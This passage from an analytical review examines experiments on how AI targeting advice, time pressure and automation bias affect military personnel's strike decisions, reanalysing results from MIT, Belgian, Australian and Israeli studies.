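The longest delays arose when an operator hadn't realised that a drone needed attention. Such delays made up 63 per cent of waiting time in the slow missions and 72 per cent in the fast ones. Missions with more of these delays had much lower scores (a correlation of −0.89). Mitchell and colleagues infer that one person can supervise only a limited number of drones, however automated the drones are.

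The seven kinds of event that changed the plan did not include jammed links, falsified positions or decoys. The choice of default would probably matter even more under such conditions. If an adversary cut the link during the countdown, the operator's veto wouldn't reach the drone, and a weapon designed like the automatic version would fire unless its designers had programmed it to hold when it lost contact. A drone that needed an order to fire would keep circling. Jamming could also keep news of a cancellation from the operator, who might then order a forbidden strike in any of the four versions.

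### Ninety seconds to replan

A second MIT experiment tested whether people turn to automation when time runs short. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked participants to assign Tomahawk cruise missiles to planned missions, with too few missiles for all of them. Each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission, a hard constraint that was part of the rules of engagement. Participants also had to give priority to the more important missions, prefer missiles with a better chance of hitting, and use ships due back in port soon.

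Boussemart and colleagues analysed the results of 16 people, mostly MIT students, who each planned missile strikes in two scenarios. Participants could match missiles to missions by hand or press a button that produced a complete plan. The computer's plan always satisfied the hard constraints but usually wasn't the best one possible, and participants knew this. One scenario allowed five minutes without interruption. In the other, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the priorities, leaving 90 seconds to replan the strike.

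Participants called on the automation more often in the interrupted scenario, where the odds of making more calls were about twice as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). The quality of their plans did not differ significantly between the scenarios. Boussemart and colleagues also looked for changes of strategy by counting three common sequences of actions, such as choosing a criterion, asking the computer for a match and then checking it. These sequences made up about 85 per cent of participants' actions, and time pressure did not significantly change how often they occurred.

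The rise in calls is limited evidence of reliance under pressure, because the interrupted scenario contained a second planning task as well as allowing less time. A person who pressed the button once for each plan would have made two calls instead of one, even without feeling hurried. Boussemart and colleagues checked that the scenarios were about equally difficult before the interruption, but this doesn't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the new orders. An experiment that reversed the priorities in both scenarios and shortened the time in only one would have separated them.

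Participants varied widely in how they used the button. Some refused to use it because they didn't know the algorithm and thought they could do better by hand, and they seemed to suffer most when the orders changed. Several said afterwards that they should have used it but had been under too much pressure to think of it. An experienced Air Force officer who was used to planning flights with a computer accepted the algorithm's plan as good enough. Another participant who trusted the algorithm took its plan, changed two assignments, and got the best result in the interrupted scenario.

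Algorithm aversion was a disadvantage in this task because the automation reliably followed the compulsory rules. An operator who accepted its plan could not assign the wrong warhead to a mission. Boussemart and colleagues don't report how many manual plans contained that error, so the experiment can't show whether the button prevented breaches.

### Wrong advice and heavy workloads

Neither MIT experiment included software that misidentified a target. Rovira and others did test wrong advice in the battlefield experiment described earlier, and found it harmful when it came as a recommendation. The MIT results don't conflict with this, because Boussemart and colleagues gave people a tool that never broke the hard constraints, and Mitchell and colleagues automated the firing of weapons at targets that headquarters had already chosen. Relying on automation is much safer in those conditions than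 when a program identifies a blurred shape.

Heavy workloads may make wrong advice more dangerous. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on people who supervise several drones, and cites a 2004 study by Biros and others which found that a high workload can lead people to use automation even when they don't trust it much. An officer who doubts a targeting program might then follow it anyway because he has no time to do the work himself. If so, training him to be sceptical would not be enough, and he would also need fewer targets to review or more time for each. But the idea that haste makes people accept more wrong strike recommendations remains a conjecture, because Biros and Rovira carried out separate experiments.

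Automation can also free people to notice things. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), participants ran a simulated reconnaissance mission with one drone and one ground robot. They had six seconds to label each target the drone detected, while also guiding the robot past obstacles, responding to radio calls and watching for units that moved on the map. People are bad at noticing such movements when something else on the screen distracts them. In an earlier study by Durlach, cited in the paper, people noticed 79 per cent of changes, but only 37 per cent when a window closed at the same moment.

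Parasuraman and colleagues compared three arrangements, in which participants labelled the targets themselves, had a recognition program throughout, or got the program only when they began to miss changes on the map. With either form of automation, participants noticed more changes, understood the situation better and felt less burdened. The program did most to help them notice changes and to reduce their workload when it came on only as needed.

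This supports the hope that machines can give people time for the parts of a decision that need attention, such as a cancelled target or a civilian vehicle entering the area. But it was a reconnaissance mission, and nobody could fire. In a strike mission, a program that switched on when the operator was struggling would take over labelling targets just when he was least able to check its labels. Whether the extra attention would make up for this depends on how often the program was wrong and whether the operator could find out independently.

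### The Air Force trial at Nellis

The US Air Force has tested AI targeting advice on a larger scale. In June 2025, the 805th Combat Training Squadron ran a four-day simulated battle called Experiment 3. AI software developed under the Maven Smart System programme gave real-time recommendations to teams that handle targets as they appear. The aims were to speed up decisions and reduce the mental load on staff. The journalist Zita Ballinger Fletcher reported on the experiment from an Air Force release.

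Observers compared the software's recommendations with the assessments of experienced personnel. According to the release, human intuition, experience and awareness of the situation complemented the software's output, and the developers used the more accurate human information to refine the algorithms. Human assessments were therefore evidently better in at least some cases. Without knowing how many, or whether the teams noticed the software's mistakes before acting on them, we can't tell how much protection their judgement provided.

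Fletcher's account gives no figures for speed or for the share of valid recommendations. It also doesn't mention whether anyone checked the recommendations, or the decisions that followed, against rules of engagement or the law. To find out whether teams saved time by skipping required checks, the observers would have had to record which checks each target required and which the team carried out.

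## Belgian drone-operator experiments with four seconds to decide

The MIT studies did not establish whether wrong machine advice does more damage when people have little time. Adriana Salatino, Arthur Prével, Emilie Caspar and Salvatore Lo Bue, a group that includes researchers from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, have come closer to an answer. They asked cadets and officers to play drone operators and decide whether to attack, with or without advice from software. The experiments record how often people attack and how responsible they say they feel. Some also measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing events through one's own actions. Three of the four researchers had earlier written *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* (2023), a review of how working with machines helps and harms human decisions.

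### A radar grid with allies at risk

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) tested 31 third- and fourth-year cadets, who had learned some IHL. Each cadet saw a grid of 2,500 cells representing a radar display. Each of 100 grey cells marked ten allied soldiers, and on two trials in three a white cell marked an enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. Attacking would kill the enemy but might also kill allies within five cells. The risk was 50 per cent for allies in the nearest cells and fell by ten percentage points with each further cell.

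A third of the trials showed no enemy, and another third showed an enemy with no allies nearby. The rest were dilemmas, with 10, 20 or 30 allies close to the enemy. Cadets had 15 seconds to choose, and then had to confirm or change their choice.

Each cadet worked with three versions of the software. The basic version drew a blue ring around the enemy to show which allies were in danger. Another version added a 12-step scale, from yellow to red, that showed the risk to allies from an attack. The most advanced version had the ring and a yes-or-no recommendation, which favoured whichever choice would result in fewer allied deaths on average.

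Cadets attacked on 99.5 per cent of the trials with an enemy and no allies at risk, on 0.8 per cent of those with no enemy, and on 54 per cent of the dilemmas. The software version did not significantly affect how often they attacked (p = 0.07).

The attack rate was a poor measure of how much cadets relied on the software's recommendations. The expected number of deaths from an attack was the number of allies in danger multiplied by their chance of dying, and holding fire always led to five deaths. With 20 allies at a 20 per cent risk, an attack would kill four on average, so the software recommended it. At a 30 per cent risk it would kill six, so the software advised against it. Attacking led to fewer expected deaths in seven of the 15 combinations that Salatino and colleagues used, more in seven, and the same number in one. A cadet who followed every recommendation would therefore have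 attacked in about half of the dilemmas, and so would a cadet who ignored the software and calculated the expected deaths correctly.

A more useful measure is the share of choices that minimised expected allied losses, which Salatino and colleagues call utilitarian. In the dilemmas, this share was 84 per cent. Over all trials, it was 94.1 per cent with the ring alone, 92.6 per cent with the risk scale and 95.8 per cent with the recommendation. Only the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was significant, so the recommendation did not clearly improve on the ring alone. Salatino and colleagues conclude that the software's input changed moral choices, but the change was small. The advice was always correct by their measure, so cadets never had to resist a bad recommendation and the experiment could not reveal automation bias.

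### An aggressive adviser and a conservative one

In the group's later study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets again decided whether to attack when there was a risk of collateral damage. They completed one block of trials without AI support, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI. This time the AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the dilemmas.

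This result is compatible with the earlier one. Software that recommends one option more often than the other can change the average attack rate, but in the radar-grid dilemmas the software recommended attacking about as often as holding fire, so its effects could cancel out.

Depending on the rules, an aggressive adviser could lead operators to engage wrongly, and a conservative one could lead them to wrongly hold fire. Where the ROE permit either choice, neither adviser causes a breach, but both influence a decision that the rules left to a person. The people who set how aggressive or conservative a program is therefore need to know which rules a unit will use it under, and may need to change the setting when the rules change.

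### Fifteen seconds or four

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) added a deadline in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. They recruited 36 cadets and officers with an average age of 26. The scenarios now included possible harm to civilians and infrastructure as well as to allies. In "attack" trials, enemies were present and there was no risk to civilians or infrastructure. In "no-attack" trials, either there were no enemies or the risk to civilians and infrastructure outweighed the military benefit. In the dilemmas, an attack would eliminate enemies but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could lead to allied losses.

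Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half of the blocks and four seconds in the other half. They made decisions both with and without AI support. Any advice appeared after they had reviewed the scenario and before they made their final choice. An image then showed a good or bad outcome, and participants rated how responsible they felt.

Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI, partly because people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions in an earlier study had caught fewer of a machine's errors when hurried. The attack rates did not support this. Participants attacked in 95.8 per cent of the attack trials, 1.8 per cent of the no-attack trials and 60.25 per cent of the dilemmas. The paper reports no effect on attacks from the deadline, the AI or anything else except the type of trial.

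Salatino and colleagues do not give separate attack rates for each deadline, but their averages limit how much the four-second deadline can have increased errors in the clear cases. Even if every wrongful attack happened under that deadline, the rate there would be only about 3.6 per cent. By the same reasoning, participants under that deadline held fire in at most about 8.4 per cent of the trials where they should have attacked. In the MIT drone experiment, operators struck about 19 per cent of the cancelled targets at the faster tempo. Those operators had to notice a message while managing four aircraft, whereas the Belgian participants had one decision to make at a time and nothing else to monitor. The two results suggest that competing demands may be more dangerous than a short deadline alone.

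Salatino and colleagues don't say whether the four-second limit included the time participants spent reviewing the scenario. If it did, the limit looks demanding, because cadets in the radar-grid experiment took 4.6 seconds on average over a dilemma when they had 15 seconds and a simpler display. If it didn't, four seconds would have been enough for many people to press a button.

Missed deadlines make the attack rates harder to interpret. When time ran out, the next trial began, so the default was to hold fire. Salatino and colleagues do not say how often this happened or whether they counted such trials as decisions not to attack. If they did, haste could have made people more willing to attack without changing the overall rate. For example, if the short deadline raised the attack rate from 60 to 67 per cent of the dilemmas participants answered, but they left one in ten unanswered, they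 would still have attacked in about 60 per cent of all the dilemmas.

The statistics also imply that only 28 of the 36 participants were included in the analysis of attacks, and 34 in the analysis of responsibility. The paper doesn't explain the exclusions. If the excluded participants were those who struggled most with the deadline, the results would underestimate the effect of haste.

An average attack rate also doesn't show how often people followed advice, and the paper doesn't report what the AI recommended or whether it was ever wrong. If the AI recommended attacks in some dilemmas and restraint in others, participants could have followed its advice closely without changing the average.

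### Advice that was plainly wrong

A later preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, directly tested the combination of haste and bad advice. Cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position, with or without AI support and under high or low time pressure. Some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Because people also make mistakes on their own, researchers can show that the advice did harm only if participants chose the wrong option more often when the AI recommended it than when they had no advice.

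Military participants showed automation bias in decisions about the use of force. With AI assistance, they were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations. Time pressure did not measurably increase this effect, and it did not significantly change moral decisions by itself. This is evidence against the conjecture, based on separate studies of workload and of wrong recommendations, that hurried operators will accept more bad strike advice.

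It is only moderately strong evidence. Testing whether haste worsens automation bias requires comparing the AI's effect under a long deadline with its effect under a short one, which is much less precise than testing whether the AI has any effect at all. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect usually takes about four times as many observations. An experiment can therefore be large enough to find automation bias but too small to find a moderate increase in it. The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so readers cannot tell from it how large an increase the experiment could have missed.

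The wrong advice was also obvious, which was sensible because the experiment needed a clear standard of error. But people may spot an obvious error as easily in four seconds as in 15. Extra time should help most when an error takes effort to find, as when a classifier labels a farm lorry as a rocket launcher and the operator has to compare the label with a second sensor. Haste might well increase automation bias in such cases, and this experiment does not rule that out. It is still worrying that participants followed obviously wrong advice at all, because errors in real targeting data will usually be harder to see.

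### How responsible participants felt

Participants in both the radar-grid and the time-pressure experiments rated their responsibility from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible). Their average ratings were as follows.

| Experiment | Condition | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Radar grid | Ring only | 84.1 |
| Radar grid | Ring and risk scale | 71.7 |
| Radar grid | Ring and recommendation | 58.6 |
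| Time pressure | Without AI | 75.2 |
| Time pressure | With AI | 69.1 |
| Time pressure | 15 seconds | 73.3 |
| Time pressure | 4 seconds | 70.8 |
| Time pressure | Dilemmas, 15 seconds | 73.8 |
| Time pressure | Dilemmas, 4 seconds | 70.3 |

People felt less responsible when software helped them, and *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* found this with both the aggressive and the conservative AI. In the radar-grid experiment, even the risk scale, which made no recommendation, significantly lowered responsibility ratings, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of the recommendation.

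The recommendation lowered ratings by about 25 points in the radar-grid experiment, while AI advice lowered them by only 6 in the time-pressure experiment. One possible reason is that cadets in the first experiment gave a single rating at the end of each block, when the software may have been on their minds, whereas participants in the second gave a rating after each decision. The shorter deadline lowered ratings by a statistically significant 2.4 points on a 200-point scale (p = 0.01), but so small a difference probably would not matter much in practice.

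Salatino and colleagues take the lower ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that haste may make people rely too much on automation. The ratings are weak evidence for this because the 2.4-point drop averages decisions made with and without AI. People may also feel less responsible for a rushed decision because someone else set the deadline, even when no machine is involved.

A lower responsibility rating may also be accurate, because a person contributes less when software does part of the work. Douer and Meyer's students gave ratings that closely followed their measured share of the decision. The Belgian experiments did not compare ratings with participants' influence on the outcome, so they can't show whether people felt less responsible than they should have.

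The drop in felt responsibility would matter more if people who felt less responsible were also more willing to attack. Salatino and colleagues expected attacks to increase in the radar-grid experiment, but they did not increase significantly, even though responsibility ratings fell sharply. Following the recommendations could not have changed the attack rate much, but a general increase in willingness to attack would have shown up in the dilemmas. In *Split-Second Decisions*, the AI lowered felt responsibility, especially under high time pressure, and also led people to follow wrong advice, but this does not show that one caused the other. Participants also seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI was wrong, which suggests that they noticed at least some of its errors.

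Results for the sense of agency were less consistent. The group measured it through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive less time between an action and its effect when the action is voluntary. In the radar-grid experiment, cadets heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after they confirmed a choice, and estimated the delay. They underestimated it by an average of 119 milliseconds in dilemmas and about 146 in the other trials, which suggests a weaker sense of agency in dilemmas. The software had no significant effect on the estimates. But Salatino and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in their program may have distributed the three delays unevenly across the types of trial. The later experiment with aggressive and conservative AIs found the opposite, a stronger sense of agency in dilemmas. Until other experiments explain the reversal, intentional binding is a poor basis for claims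 about how AI affects military decisions.

Military service may affect the sense of agency. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, found that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so to help someone. Rejecting software's advice could feel like disobedience, although it is not, in a unit where superiors expect operators to approve what the software recommends. The length and type of military experience may also matter. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) tested this by comparing junior with senior cadets, and cadets with privates. An average for officer cadets may therefore not apply to enlisted drone crews.

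How the software is described could also affect who gets blamed. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) discusses an experiment by Petersen and Almor on harm that involved an AI system. People assigned responsibility differently depending on whether the text said that "Dr. AI" had given the advice or that someone had used an AI system to advise. The wording had less effect on people familiar with such systems. A force that wants operators to feel responsible for their decisions might therefore start with how its manuals describe the software.

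### From dilemmas to rules of engagement

Participants in the radar-grid and time-pressure experiments had no rules of engagement to follow, so an attack rate of 60 per cent in the dilemmas does not measure breaches. Two people could weigh the same civilian risk against the same military advantage, reach different decisions, and both act lawfully. Only the attack and no-attack trials had answers that the researchers treated as correct, and participants made few errors in those.

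The radar-grid dilemmas are even further from the law of targeting, because the people at risk were allied soldiers and the proportionality rule in IHL protects civilians. But ROE could have covered these cases. If a commander had ordered cadets to choose the option that would lose fewer allied lives on average, the 84 per cent of choices that were utilitarian would have been a rough measure of compliance. Nobody gave that order, and the cadets did not know how the software produced its recommendations.

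A similar change would make the civilian scenarios relevant to ROE. Researchers could tell participants that the non-combatant casualty cut-off value is zero and then have the AI recommend a strike that might kill civilians. Anyone who followed the recommendation would have broken a stated rule, however they weighed the military advantage. Comparing long and short deadlines would show whether time pressure leads to more breaches.

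Officers helped choose the scenarios for *Split-Second Decisions*, according to its supplementary material. A panel of five expert officers assessed 128 situations that varied in the importance of the target and the risks to civilians, buildings and allied troops. They rated 15 as clear cases for attack, 15 as clear cases against, and 55 as morally demanding. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of the 55. The researchers used 15 of the situations in which at least one officer would have attacked.

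The officers chose to attack 20 per cent of the time. If this figure covers the final 15 dilemmas, exactly one officer in five would have attacked in each. If it covers all 55, the officers may have been much more willing to attack in the 15 that the researchers kept. The difference affects what counts as following bad advice. A recommendation to attack is at least doubtful if four officers out of five would hold fire, but it may be reasonable if most of them would attack. Either way, a vote among officers does not settle what the law or a particular set of ROE would require.

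A four-second limit is also unusual for a planned drone strike. An operator watching a group of enemies on the ground can often wait, unless they are about to fire on someone, so such a short deadline would usually be imposed on the operator rather than required by the situation.

Real operators also have more than two options. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, criticises earlier research for relying on short interactions and dilemmas that leave no room for intermediate choices. Under ROE, a soldier in doubt often has to do something other than attack or drop the matter, such as refer the decision upwards, as the Iraq card required. An operator might also ask for another sensor, wait for civilians to leave or choose a smaller weapon. In the time-pressure experiment, a participant who wanted to do any of these things could only decline to attack or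 let the time run out.

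## Australian cadets deciding whether to shoot

The Belgian participants had no rules of engagement to follow. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 Australian officer cadets an order specifying when they could open fire, and scored each decision against it. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes the same experiments in more detail. Labels on the screen did not significantly affect whether cadets decided correctly. Many cadets shot a person holding a camera, regardless of the label.

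### The task and the order to fire

Cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy each played the gunner of a remote weapon system 500 metres from a checkpoint, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 filmed clips of about 20 seconds each and could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse. If a cadet did nothing, the clip ended, so the default was to hold fire.

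Cadets could fire only after a positive identification of hostile intent. During the experiment they saw the Red Card, a pocket card that lists the Australian Army's basic conditions for opening fire. The briefing also warned them that civilians in the area carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not make someone an enemy.

In the first series of clips, a stranger in civilian or military clothing came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera and approached one of the cadet's colleagues. In the second series, a man or woman holding a gun or a phone walked past a colleague. Some clips had no labels, and others had correct or incorrect text labels that imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial Australian program that draws boxes around objects and names them.

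Shooting counted as correct if the person held a rifle or gun, and holding fire counted as correct if the person held a camera or phone, so shooting a person who held a camera was a wrongful engagement. This measures compliance more closely than the Belgian attack rates do, but imperfectly. The person produced the object only in the last part of the clip. A cadet who fired before any sign of hostile intent would have broken the order, but the shot would have counted as correct if the object turned out to be a rifle. The researchers also marked a cadet wrong if he honestly believed the camera was a rifle.

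### The effect of the labels

Fifty-four cadets watched clear footage in August 2024, and the labels had no effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the footage and showed it to 27 other cadets in September.

The researchers estimated how the label, the object and the person's clothing or gender affected the chance of a correct decision, using a separate model for each round of each series. The labels had no significant effect in any of the four models. In the first series, cadets did much worse with the camera than with the rifle, with coefficients of −1.72 on clear footage (standard error 0.18) and −1.67 on blurred footage (0.22). In the second series, they did significantly worse with the phone than with the gun, but only on blurred footage. They also judged men more accurately than women in that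 series.

### How often cadets shot the wrong person

Dobos and colleagues give only the coefficients, which say little to most readers about how often cadets made mistakes. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues confirm that the model is a binary logistic regression with effects coding, so anyone can convert the coefficients into probabilities. For the first series on clear footage, averaging over clothing and labels, the chance of a correct decision is:

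p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = 0.84 − 1.72 × D

For the rifle, D is −1, so x is 2.56 and p is about 93 per cent. For the camera, D is 1, so x is −0.88 and p is about 29 per cent. These percentages are calculated from the published coefficients and appear in neither paper, but they agree well with the reported results. Their average is 61.1 per cent, exactly the accuracy that Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues give for this series. For a person in military clothing with an incorrect label, the researchers' own conversion gives 93.69 per cent for the rifle and 32.14 per cent for the camera.

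The same calculation for all four models gives the following estimates of how often cadets fired.

| Object | Correct decision | Fired, clear footage | Fired, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Shoot | 93% | 82% |
| Camera | Hold fire | 71% | 86% |
| Gun | Shoot | 96% | 98% |
| Phone | Hold fire | 6% | 13% |

Cadets therefore often wrongly shot the person holding the camera, with or without the machine. On clear footage, the coefficients imply that they shot this person about 68 per cent of the time with no label, 71 per cent with a correct label and 73 per cent with an incorrect one. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Promotion of OP 40*, a summary by the researchers, describes the object as a long-lens camera and tentatively concludes that participants confused it with the rifle shown in other clips.

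In signal detection terms, cadets' sensitivity (d') in the first series was about 0.9 on clear footage and roughly zero on blurred footage, where they could not tell the camera from the rifle. In the second series it was above 3 in both rounds. The criterion (c) in the first series was about −1, more likely because the camera looked almost as threatening to cadets as the rifle did than because they were ready to fire on weak evidence. A value that low would normally suggest such readiness, but the same cadets rarely shot people with phones.

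Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude instead that participants hesitated to shoot. They write that on clear footage cadets were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire, and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have shot. Half the clips showed a weapon, so those rates would give an overall accuracy of about 82.5 per cent, but they report 77.6. The numbers fit much better if 96.1 per cent of decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9 per cent of shots were correct. In that case, cadets fired in about two thirds of the clips, and 31 per cent of their shots were at someone who posed no threat. On blurred footage, that share was 37 per cent. An army that accepted the original reading might train its gunners to fire more readily, when their main problem was shooting people who posed no threat.

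### Why the null result is weak evidence

The labels may have had an effect even though none was statistically significant. The standard errors for the label coefficients ranged from 0.21 to 0.43. The most precise estimate, for a correct label in the first series on clear footage, was 0.00, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.41 to 0.41. For the camera clips, that interval is consistent with a correct label raising the rate of wrongful shots from 71 to 78 per cent, or reducing it to 62 per cent, which would matter to an army.

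The models also estimate a single effect of labels for both objects, although labels could improve decisions about the camera far more than decisions about the rifle, which cadets already judged well. If the clips were evenly distributed, cadets made only about 54 decisions about a correctly labelled camera in the first round and 27 in the second.

One label result came close to significance. In the first series on blurred footage, the coefficient for having no label was −0.55, about 1.8 times its standard error. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues do not mark it as significant, but they mark the clothing coefficient on clear footage, which is also 1.8 times its standard error. Neither would be significant in the usual two-sided test at the 0.05 level. The pattern behind the −0.55 is also hard to interpret and may well be chance, because cadets did best with incorrect labels, which neither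 useful advice nor automation bias would produce.

A more serious problem is that the labels were unreliable. As many clips had incorrect labels as correct ones. If a wrong label called a camera a weapon and a weapon something harmless, the labels were no more accurate than chance, and a sensible cadet would have learned to ignore them. The briefing had warned participants that labels could be wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest making the labels 80 per cent reliable in future experiments. People may rely much more on a program that is usually right, including when it is wrong.

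The labels also only named things; they did not recommend shooting, and no weapon fired by itself. In Rovira's battlefield experiment, wrong recommendations misled people, so the Australian result provides little evidence about software that proposes targets and even less about a weapon that fires unless someone stops it.

The researchers also didn't vary the time available. Several participants found the 20-second clips too slow and felt no urgency, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues acknowledge that people with so much time may have needed the labels less. The experiment therefore can't show whether time pressure would have made cadets follow the labels more or shoot wrongfully even more often.

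Blurring the footage in the second round was a reasonable attempt to make the labels more useful, but the participants also differed between rounds. In the second round, 44 per cent were in their second year, compared with none in the first. Fewer had completed the introductory course in military ethics (33 per cent against 57), and more had experience of similar scenarios (33 per cent against 11). These differences may explain some of the difference in results.

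### Why cadets disregarded the labels

Many participants said they stopped trusting the AI after noticing its first mistake, even when later labels were correct. Researchers have also found distrust of algorithmic advice among Israeli personnel. The Australian cadets' distrust was mostly justified because the labels were wrong so often. But it would be harmful if they carried it over to a better program, since a correct label on the camera was the kind of warning that could have prevented a wrongful engagement.

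Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar technology. This might help explain why the results differ from those of *Robots in the moral loop*, in which about half of the cadets changed their choice in a moral dilemma after receiving advice. Cadets who think they see a rifle believe they already have the answer, but looking harder at a screen cannot help them decide how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives.

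After each clip, the cadets said whether they felt they had made the right decision, and most felt they had, even when they were wrong. They were more confident in the blurred round, although they were less accurate. This is a problem for rules that rely on a soldier's own sense of certainty. A gunner who is sure that a camera is a rifle has no reason to refer the decision upwards, as the Iraq card required in cases of doubt. He would need a second sensor, or a program he trusts, to make him doubt what he sees.

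Cadets also rated how the labels had affected each decision. On clear footage with correct labels, they reported no effect in 51.8 per cent of responses, a positive effect in 29.1 per cent and a negative effect in 19.1 per cent. They reported more influence on blurred footage, where 37.7 per cent of responses rated the effect of correct labels as positive and 45.2 per cent rated the effect of incorrect labels as negative. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues take this as a sign that people relied more on the labels when they could see less.

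The cadets' decisions do not show that correct labels helped or that incorrect ones hurt. Over both series of blurred clips, cadets were right 69.4 per cent of the time with correct labels, 72.2 per cent with incorrect ones and 66.7 per cent with none. Perhaps the labels changed how confident cadets felt without changing what they did. The researchers also think that cadets judged a label by whether it matched what they already believed, which would explain why they rated the effect of incorrect labels on blurred footage as positive in 22.1 per cent of responses. If so, these ratings measure agreement more than influence, and a force would learn little about whether a targeting program had helped its operators by asking them.

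### The 2023 pilot

An earlier pilot had suggested the opposite. *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield* (Molloy, Huybers and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan for it. Role players would act out scenes with weapons and protected symbols in front of a camera on a disabled remote weapon. An operator elsewhere would watch the annotated picture and decide whether to press a firing button that did nothing.

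McLaughlin (2023) reported in *Gunning for an edge* that the exercise took three days and used Athena AI itself. The program could identify weapons, vehicles, and signs that a gunner should hold fire, such as a red cross or raised hands. On the first day, the team set up and recorded the scenarios with role players. Participants, mainly second- and third-year cadets, went through them without AI on the second day and with it on the third.

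Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that the labels appeared to have some influence on moral decisions in the pilot, but that their later experiments did not confirm this. One reason to give the pilot less weight is that the AI was switched on only on the second day. If the same cadets took part on both days, they had already practised by then, and if different cadets took part, the two groups may have differed in other ways. The 2024 experiments avoided this problem by showing labelled and unlabelled clips in random order. But they also replaced a working program with imitation labels that were wrong half the time, so the pilot's cadets may have had better reason to pay attention to the labels.

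## Advice from an algorithm or from a person

The Australian cadets may have disregarded the labels because so many were wrong, or because a machine produced them. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving people the same kind of advice and telling some that it comes from software and others that it comes from a person. Four studies have compared human and machine advisers with military participants. In the largest, participants trusted the machine less. In the other three, the source had little effect on participants' decisions.

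### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers were Yahli Shereshevsky, a lawyer, and Michael Gross, a political scientist, both at the University of Haifa, and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech. They reconstructed the interface and functions of a decision-support system that armed forces use for targeting, and tested how it affected decisions about strikes. In their University of Haifa project plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wrote that staff might defer to software because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because they worry about the software's limits and who would answer for its mistakes.

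The results supported the second possibility. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the difference, and the researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. His summary gives the direction of the effects but not the approval rates, so readers can't tell from it how large the effects were.

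A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) gives some further details second-hand. According to the comment, the second experiment showed three pieces of source data with each strike, and men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If this is accurate, both the evidence and participants' feelings about the enemy affected their decisions, and changing the software would not remove the influence of those feelings.

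It made sense for participants to be more cautious when more civilians were at risk. Applying the extra caution mainly to the machine is harder to justify, since acting on an officer's mistaken report would kill the same people. But a commander can have good reasons to treat the two sources differently. He can question an officer about a report, and his ROE may forbid him to rely on a particular source. If that source is the software, he complies with the ROE by rejecting its nomination.

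Algorithm aversion also does not show that participants were good at rejecting bad strikes. Suppose they approved 60 per cent of the unlawful strikes that the software proposed and 70 per cent of those that an officer proposed. Researchers comparing the two sources would find algorithm aversion, even though participants had accepted most of the machine's mistakes. An experiment can test whether people follow a machine against other evidence only if it includes wrong recommendations and gives participants some means of recognising them.

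### Explanations and the evidence they add

*Black Box Warfare* reports in its abstract that features explaining a recommendation reduced aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the algorithm's proposals. For compliance with ROE, it matters whether participants approved more of the right strikes or just more strikes overall.

An approval rate doesn't show whether an explanation improved a reviewer's judgement or only made him more willing to approve. In the invented example used earlier, a program flags 90 lawful targets and 45 unlawful ones. A reviewer who distrusts it approves 80 per cent of the lawful flags and 20 per cent of the unlawful ones, which results in 72 lawful attacks and 9 wrongful ones. An explanation then raises his approval rate from 60 to 70 per cent of all flags. If it helped him recognise lawful targets, the result might be 85.5 lawful attacks and still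 only 9 wrongful ones. If it made him more willing to approve but no better at telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, the result would be about 80 lawful attacks and 14.5 wrongful ones, with the same fall in his aversion.

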